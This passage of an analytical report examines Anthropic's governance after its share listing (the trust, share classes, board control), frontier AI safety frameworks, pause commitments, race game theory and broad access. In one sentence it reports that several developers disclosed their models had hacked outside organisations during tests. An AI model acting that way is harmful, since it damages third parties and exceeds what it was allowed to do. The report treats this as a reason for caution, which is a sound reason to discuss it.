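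Anthropic's directors could therefore lawfully choose any option in the hypothetical release decision, from selling to everyone despite a 1% risk of an accident to a delay that earns nothing. Their choice depends on who they are, which in turn depends on who elects them. Anthropic described the current arrangement for electing directors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, shortly before it sold shares to the public. The sale raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

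### A trust with a single share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, meaning it holds property to pursue an aim rather than to benefit named people. It holds one Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by Anthropic's outside lawyers, presents the trust as the company's main addition to the standard public benefit corporation. Anthropic wanted a structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors earn a profit.

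The trust has five seats, and no trustee may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so stockholders cannot vote them out. They advise the board and the executives, but they don't run the company or set its strategy.

The trustees' task is to help Anthropic balance commercial success with the public good, not to put safety ahead of everything else. Anthropic described the trust's role this way in July 2026, when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would become a trustee. The trustees therefore have much the same aim as the directors, but their incentives differ because a director who owns Anthropic shares gets richer if a risky launch succeeds and a trustee doesn't.

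Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the company's directors within four years. By May 2026 the trust had elected four of the seven, about a year early. Then one of the four, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, stepped down on 22 May.

His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the certificate on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the certificate gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. For several months, then, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and Amodei could decide any vote that split the two groups. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

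The trust also had an empty seat that month. Its four members were Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (UA.News, *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). None of them made a career in AI safety. The first five trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

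Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes after a close reading of the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair description of its members. Their limited safety expertise may matter less than it would on a committee that reviews test results, since trustees mostly judge people. But they also need to recognise when the directors they chose are accepting too much risk, and would depend heavily on advice to do so.

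### Five classes of shares

Until the listing, the trust was the most unusual part of Anthropic's structure. The prospectus added a second source of control, held by the founders. The table combines two accounts of the share classes, one from Mowshowitz and one from International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
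|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders; one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The LTBT; one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
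| E | Employees other than the seven founders | A few special matters | No |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If Class A holders can cast A votes on a general matter, the founders' share carries

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004A.

If Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the founders get about 10.04 billion, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' votes would rise to about 12.05 billion, so the company can raise money without weakening their control. Each founder also has more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some options and unvested stock, so together they would normally cast well over 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

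Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and on most matters any four of the seven can direct its share. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, if the founders deadlocked and 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, it would pass by 60% to 40%. Public investors therefore have real influence only when the founders cannot agree.

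The founders' control ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition follows, and Anthropic then takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Control could become very concentrated before their number falls below three, because if only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Their tenth of the company was worth nearly $150bn at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If a cautious decision reduced Anthropic's value by $100bn, the founders would lose about $10bn on paper, or $2bn after allowing for the pledges. Either loss would probably not change how people this rich live. But a founder might still want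 the money for the charities, or want to win the race with OpenAI for non-financial reasons.

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but they have other ways to influence Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $110bn on Amazon's cloud services and $111bn on Google's, "regardless of actual usage". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease equipment and services total about $895bn. Anthropic owes $69.8bn of that within 12 months and had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

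Anthropic could probably survive a pause of several months. A pause of several years would be much harder, whoever sat on its board, because the bills would continue after the new revenue stopped. The suppliers it would still have to pay are the "superstakeholders" that the Harvard Law Review warned about.

### Who fills the seven board seats

After the listing, the trust still elects four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three, and the founders' share dominates those elections.

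| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Who elects and removes them after the listing | Who could override that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Class T seats | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy | The trust | On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together |
| Three other seats | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi | Voting stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' share | Nobody, as long as a majority of the founders agree |

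Before the listing, common stockholders elected the two Amodeis to the board, and outside investors with preferred stock had a guaranteed seat, to which they elected Razavi. The founders can now fill that seat too, although they may prefer to keep someone investors trust.

Mowshowitz describes one of the trust's four board seats as "trickier" than the rest. Four of seven is the smallest possible majority, so a condition on a single seat could matter a great deal. For example, if the trustees needed someone else's consent to fill it, that person could refuse and leave the trust with three of six directors.

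The two kinds of control reinforce each other in one important case. Anthropic could stop being a public benefit corporation only with both a board resolution and a stockholder vote. The trust's four directors could refuse the resolution, and the founders could defeat the vote, so a bidder who bought every share on the stock market could not secure either. This is a strong defence against the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales feared.

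Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to a Reuters story in KSL, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. Public stockholders could then elect the directors who don't hold the trust's seats, but an outsider would need several years to replace all of those directors. Even after winning every one of those elections, the outsider would have only three of the seven directors as long as the Class T share existed. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

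Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company", which the Nasdaq stock exchange exempts from some of its rules on independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. An arrangement meant to make the board more independent of management has thus allowed an executive onto the committee where independence arguably matters most. The damage is limited, since the trust can choose its own directors and the audit and pay committees are fully independent.

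The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members when Anthropic filed the prospectus were Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in the first Trump White House. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so the trustees indirectly choose who leads the board's work on safety. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company must also decide when a promising product is safe enough to sell. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to a nonprofit and considers only the mission, Anthropic's committee belongs to the company's own board, and its members have the usual balancing duty.

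### If the trust wanted to replace the chief executive

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei was releasing models too quickly and should be removed, but all seven founders wanted him to stay, the trustees could not dismiss him. NDTV Profit points out that the prospectus gives the trustees power over directors, while the board appoints and removes the chief executive.

The trustees would first have to persuade the four Class T directors. If two of the four disagreed, the trustees could replace them with people who shared their concerns. The new directors would owe their duty to the company, not the trust, so they would have to examine the evidence and decide for themselves. This would take at least a few days, and probably weeks if the trustees had no candidates ready.

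The Class T directors could dismiss Amodei by four votes to three if all four of their seats were full. If one were empty, the vote could tie at three to three. Under the October certificate, the chief executive would break the tie, so Amodei could in principle keep his job, though a court might object to his voting on it. Trustees who expect a serious dispute with management therefore have a good reason to fill every vacancy early.

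The founders' 50.1% would not help them at this stage because stockholders don't vote on who is chief executive. However, they control the elections for three board seats, so they could keep Amodei on the board, where he might sit with the directors who had dismissed him.

The founders' best response would be to turn to the employees, because Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the two groups together to overrule the trust. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Two engineers with equal stakes in the company could therefore have very different numbers of votes. The rule favours people who have given up some financial interest, but it also favours early employees, who have the most valuable stock to give.

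OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, but they reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. A similar revolt at Anthropic could also have legal force. The trust is therefore legally weaker than OpenAI's old board was, but perhaps not much weaker in practice. A formal vote might even produce a better decision than an open letter, because employees could hear the trustees' reasons and wouldn't need to fear that everyone else was about to leave for Microsoft.

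In theory, a determined board could also try to end the founders' control by dismissing five of the seven from the company. Only "continuing" founders vote in Founder LLC, so if dismissal ends a founder's membership, this would start the countdown to the end of their control. But the countdown lasts 90 days plus 450 days, or about a year and a half, which would leave the remaining founders and the employees plenty of time to overrule the trust. Losing five founders at once would also badly damage the company.

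So the trust could probably force a change of chief executive, but it could make the change last only if enough employees accepted it.

### What Anthropic warns its investors about

Anthropic has tried to head off investor complaints about its board giving up profit for safety. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a September 2026 draft of the company's prospectus. In it, Anthropic wrote that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". It also warned that it might delay or abandon business opportunities in pursuit of its public benefit.

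The draft mentions conflicts with "short, medium or long-term" financial interests. By including the long term, Anthropic reserves the right to make financial sacrifices it will never recoup, which public benefit corporation law allows.

A warning like this is weak evidence that the company will make such sacrifices. Lawyers put every plausible danger into a prospectus, because a company is much harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 94 pages long. But Mowshowitz thinks the company understated both the danger from AI and how much it would sacrifice for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

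Anthropic also disclosed that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against. That gives stockholders a financial reason to want caution. But if Anthropic went bankrupt after an accident, they would lose only their shares, while the public would bear the rest of the harm. An investor who cared only about money would therefore accept more risk than the public would.

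### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known objection to the trust was published more than two years before the listing. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, noted that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large a vote this would take. Outsiders therefore could not rule out that a few large investors might together have enough votes, in which case the trustees could do nothing those investors disliked.

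Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic was taking credit for the trust as a safeguard without showing that it worked, but did not claim to know that it was powerless. Such a trust has to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which would be hard even with a well-written agreement. Events at OpenAI had also shown that real power can differ from what is on paper.

Anthropic allowed an override because it considered the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in the design without the trustees' permission. Its 2023 announcement described the override provisions as failsafes, which would require larger majorities as the trust gained seats. The override is the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter favour.

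Stein-Perlman later obtained the certificate, which contained the voting thresholds for amending the provisions on the trust. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman found nothing alarming and considered this "a small positive update", but kept the original concerns. By October 2026 the certificate had changed again, and loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required large majorities of several share classes and the trust's consent. So any way to remove the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

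The prospectus disclosed the listed company's governance arrangement, and Mowshowitz's reading of it changes Stein-Perlman's objection considerably. Amazon and Google, the investors most people would have worried about, hold shares with no ordinary votes. The trust has also used its power to elect directors, so it has some power. But the people who can overrule it now include the founders, who run the company.

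That is an improvement if the trust is meant to restrain outside investors who want faster growth, since they would have to get past both the trustees and the founders. But the trust is a fairly weak check on the founders. If the executives became overconfident about a dangerous model, they could ask their own employees to help overrule the body that objected. Those employees would know the technology better than most investors, but many would also have spent months building the model.

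Anthropic's defenders would answer that no structure can protect a mission from both a company's founders and its staff, because the staff can always leave. According to Time, when worried investors and clients asked in November 2023 whether Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic's structure gives his claim some support. Its trustees are not directors, so they cannot dismiss a chief executive by surprise, and everyone involved would have some warning. The same delay would be a disadvantage if the trustees needed to stop a release quickly.

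Reuters also reported that Anthropic told investors directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share. That is true but not very reassuring, because those provisions require directors to balance competing interests, and a hostile holder of the share could choose the four directors who do the balancing.

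### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has kept at least one stated limit even though doing so clearly hurt the company. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded it a contract worth up to $200m. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

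Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm.

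The contract's full value was only a little over 1% of the $16.96bn in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. The designation was potentially much more expensive because it could also discourage the many businesses that sell to the military from using Claude. Anthropic could have avoided these costs by accepting the government's terms. But its refusal may also have attracted some customers and recruits who admired it, so the net cost is hard to estimate.

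The appeals court's reasoning could make similar limits riskier for developers in the future. A developer has to keep some control over its models to enforce restrictions on their use, and the court accepted that this control can itself count against the developer.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes put a principle before revenue. It provides little evidence about the trust, because the executives wanted to refuse and the trustees did not need to overrule anyone. A company without a trust could have made the same choice under Delaware law. The dispute would have tested the trust if Amodei had wanted to sign and the trust's directors had stopped him.

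## When may a company relax its safety rules because of competitors?

A certificate of incorporation can put safety first or require directors to balance it against profit, but neither rule determines whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Developers address that question in their safety frameworks, usually through a threshold rule. The company promises not to release a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, and sometimes not to develop it further, unless specified safeguards are in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

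Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead at OpenAI. A company that adopts expensive safeguards may fall behind rivals that don't, and some developers have written down what they might do in that situation.

### Three frameworks compared

The latest texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

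| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A "highly capable" model, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safety measures | "High" ability, before release; "Critical" ability, during development too | A "critical capability level", if Google judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
| Who may let work go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the LTBT as well | Company leaders, who may reject their safety advisers' recommendation; the SSC oversees them | Google's own staff and committees |
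| Can rivals' conduct change the rule? | Yes, in either direction | Yes, on four conditions | Possibly |
| What the company must publish if it does | How rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to get regulation | An acknowledgement that it is adjusting its requirements | Nothing specific to rivals |

A model counts as highly capable under Anthropic's policy if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

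Anthropic must then delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must at least match their precautions.

Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the obligation that depends on a clear lead will rarely apply. The other obligation doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. When several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic has to explain its decision but doesn't have to delay.

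If a comparison with rivals "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the decision, so the trustees can veto it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, also decides how to interpret it and could conclude that the comparison played only a minor role.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 5, OpenAI could drop to 6, and lower still if the rival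 then weakened its own.

The condition about overall risk limits this, but less than it appears to when several companies use the same reasoning. If five developers each relax their safeguards enough to add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, together they add 0.5 percentage points, even though each can fairly call its own contribution small.

Google is less explicit. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The April 2026 update added a new kind of capability level and a higher security standard. The newsletter frontierrisk welcomed both changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but called the new governance section "thin" and said the framework still depended on internal judgement.

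None of the three companies seems to have published a new version of its framework in the autumn of 2026, though OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, before it had confirmed Astra's Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023 and that the company was rewriting it because its models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. In November, Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its share listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

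### Why OpenAI has a second framework

OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It uses legal definitions, including thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the Preparedness Framework to define catastrophic risk differently and to go beyond what the law requires.

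A company can benefit from keeping its compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. If regulators can punish it for breaking a published promise, it has a reason to promise them only what the law demands and to put more ambitious or experimental rules elsewhere. Without that separation, lawyers might insist on weakening the ambitious rules. The drawback is that the strictest promises may end up in the document that is hardest to enforce. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has made this complaint about Anthropic. He says it was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that the framework has no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

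### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic accepted, in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

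The main text of that rule committed Anthropic to stop if the risk from its own models passed a threshold. A footnote made an exception, letting the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic later said the rule applied whether or not other developers did the same, which is slightly too strong given the footnote.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to achieve regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for keeping catastrophic risk low across the industry. Anthropic now says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

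Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It prefers to require a convincing argument that a model is safe, though it admits that companies may disagree about what is convincing.

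Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before keeping it had become intolerable. This has some merit, because changing a rule in advance is more honest than breaking it in an emergency. But it also removed the obligation to pause in the circumstances where a pause would hurt the company most and employees or regulators would most need a text to cite.

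The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. That month, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification is more a correction of a misreading than a replacement for the promise.

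Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. The change also mattered outside Anthropic. Frameworks like this one served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

### The statement before the share listing

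On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that began "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the center's main charges were that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from its commitments, including the promise to pause; that it was racing towards AI that could improve itself beyond human control; and that it had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

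The signatories included both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. The economist Oliver Hart, who wrote about "amoral drift" with Luigi Zingales, signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. The charge about the promise is accurate, but the suggestion that Anthropic retreated quietly is less fair, because it announced the change, gave its reasons and keeps the old versions online.

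Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly decisions, including the delay of Claude Mythos, strict filters on biology questions, the clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The list is a reasonable defence against the accusation that Anthropic never sacrifices anything, but it doesn't address the complaint about the promise, because a company that holds back by choice this year can decide not to next year.

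### Is it pointless to pause alone?

A pair of small games can test Anthropic's argument. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back until their safeguards are ready. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and they cover everything the firm cares about, including its fear of an accident. In the first game, racing always pays:

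| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second game, each firm prefers to hold back if the other does:

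| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only reason to race now is to avoid being left behind. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so A should hold back when p is above one half. Two firms with identical goals could race or hold back depending only on what they expect of each other.

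In both games, a firm that pauses while the other races gets less than it would by racing, which supports Anthropic's reluctance to bind itself. But Anthropic's argument is about the safety of the world, which the firms' payoffs don't measure. Suppose each racing firm independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If A pauses and B carries on as before, the chance falls to 1%, so A's pause alone removes nearly half the risk.

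A's pause makes the world less safe only if it raises B's risk from 1% to more than 1.99%. This could happen if B took over A's customers and best researchers, or if A's safety research had been protecting B as well. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason, and these reasons may be valid for a long pause. They are much less convincing for a pause of a few weeks, which would hardly change who leads the industry. So the argument better supports limiting how long a company must wait alone than removing the obligation to wait.

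### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can avoid both extremes by promising to hold back as long as its rivals do. In the second game, this promise needs little enforcement, because A wants to keep it once B holds back. A only has to convince B that it is sincere, which raises B's estimate of p.

The promise can also work in the first game, but only if A cannot break it. If A will copy whatever B does, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B holds back. If nothing binds A, though, A would then be tempted to race and collect 4, and B would expect this. A policy that Anthropic's own board can amend provides only modest reassurance that the company would keep such a promise.

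Both versions also assume that A can see what B is doing. Suppose B can race in secret, and an inspector catches it with probability d. A races if the inspector reports cheating. B then gets 1 when caught and 4 when not, which averages 4 − 3d. If the inspector also wrongly accuses an honest B with probability f, A races in response and B gets 0, so honesty is worth 3(1 − f). B prefers to be honest when

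d − f > 1/3.

An inspector who catches 60% of secret races and wrongly accuses 10% of honest firms is good enough, but one who catches only 30% is not, even with no false accusations. Reducing false accusations also helps, because a firm that expects them has less reason to behave well.

Checking an AI developer is hard because training happens inside private data centres and the quality of safeguards is a matter of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether its conditions apply. Its promise to match careful rivals therefore depends on those rivals letting someone inspect their training and safeguards.

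METR has shown that outsiders can get some of this information, though one invited review is far less than routine inspection of every competitor. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was doing more of the work. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, though the definition covers AI capabilities as a whole.

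### The calls for a slower pace

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as having disclosed by September 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month. He accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Amodei then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of both companies called for regulation and independent testing before release.

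Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected other motives, including influencing future rules and appealing to investors by seeming cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes in war.

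A firm can sincerely ask for a general slowdown while it races. In the first game, each firm does best by racing, yet both would gain from a rule that stopped them. But a firm could make the same public appeal while hoping for a weak rule, so the text of its proposals is better evidence of what it wants. When Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill leaked that autumn, it did not include the ideas in Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said some of the ideas were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law.

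On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

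No rival had agreed to match Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had also paused some of its training alone in August. Both companies have therefore briefly held back alone, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to do, and neither seems to have suffered much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's price can move for many reasons. Closing security holes also protects a company's trade secrets, so part of the delay would have been worthwhile anyway. The delay may still help others to hold back, since it gives them better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an essay could.

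Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that blocks companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He would also require outside testing and place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". The evaluators would provide the missing inspection, and the power to block models would change the payoffs. In the first game, a certain penalty of more than 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other firm does.

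An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that their models are, in most cases, no more than six to 12 months behind American ones. If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a nine-month lead would disappear in 18 months.

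## How do the documents define and limit broad access?

A developer that delays a model for safety also keeps it from people who would have used it well. Its obligation to them depends on which kind of broad access it promised: use of a system, access to the underlying research or weights, or a share in the resulting gains and in decisions about the system.

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used "democratising" to mean four things: wider use of the technology, wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. These goals can conflict. For example, if the public wants a dangerous model restricted, giving the public more influence means fewer people can use the model. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, since wide use is only worth having if the people it affects want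 it. They suggest that companies use the term "broad accessibility" when they only mean "available to everyone".

Limiting who can use an AI system also doesn't have to limit who benefits from it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people need but some could use to design poisons. A small group of vetted chemists could use the tool, and everyone could still get the medicines they develop.

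Researchers are vague about access too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, of the papers it examined that claimed to democratise some technology, 75% stated no goal for doing so and 59% did not explain how it would happen.

### Promises with and without numbers

The main promises in the recent texts of OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much an outsider could check:

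| Promise | Kind of access | Number | Date | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a personal AGI for "everyone on Earth" | Use | Everyone | None | None named |
| OpenAI: key decisions about AI through democratic processes | Decisions | None | None | None named |
| OpenAI Foundation: spending on health, jobs, resilience and communities | Gains | At least $1bn | Within a year of March 2026 | The Foundation |
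| Anthropic: advanced AI for "as many users as possible" | Use | None | None | None named |

Altman and Pachocki gave no date for the goal of a personal AGI when they set it in June 2026. They did give one for another goal, automated research, writing that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI is still far from the access goal, since ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about one person in seven. It is unclear whether a free account with a daily limit would count as a personal AGI.

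In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) committed to making its technology "freely and safely accessible". As evidence, it cited a user base with as many women as men and more people earning under $100,000 than over. The income standard is very easy to meet because most of the world's workers earn less than that. Neither figure measures how much people can use the technology or which models they get.

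The most precise promise concerns gains from AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) said the Foundation's planned $1bn was partly a start on an earlier $25bn commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and named the people in charge of both programmes. A billion dollars is about 12 cents per person alive, but the Foundation plans to spend much of it on research, and a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would be worth far more to people than the cash.

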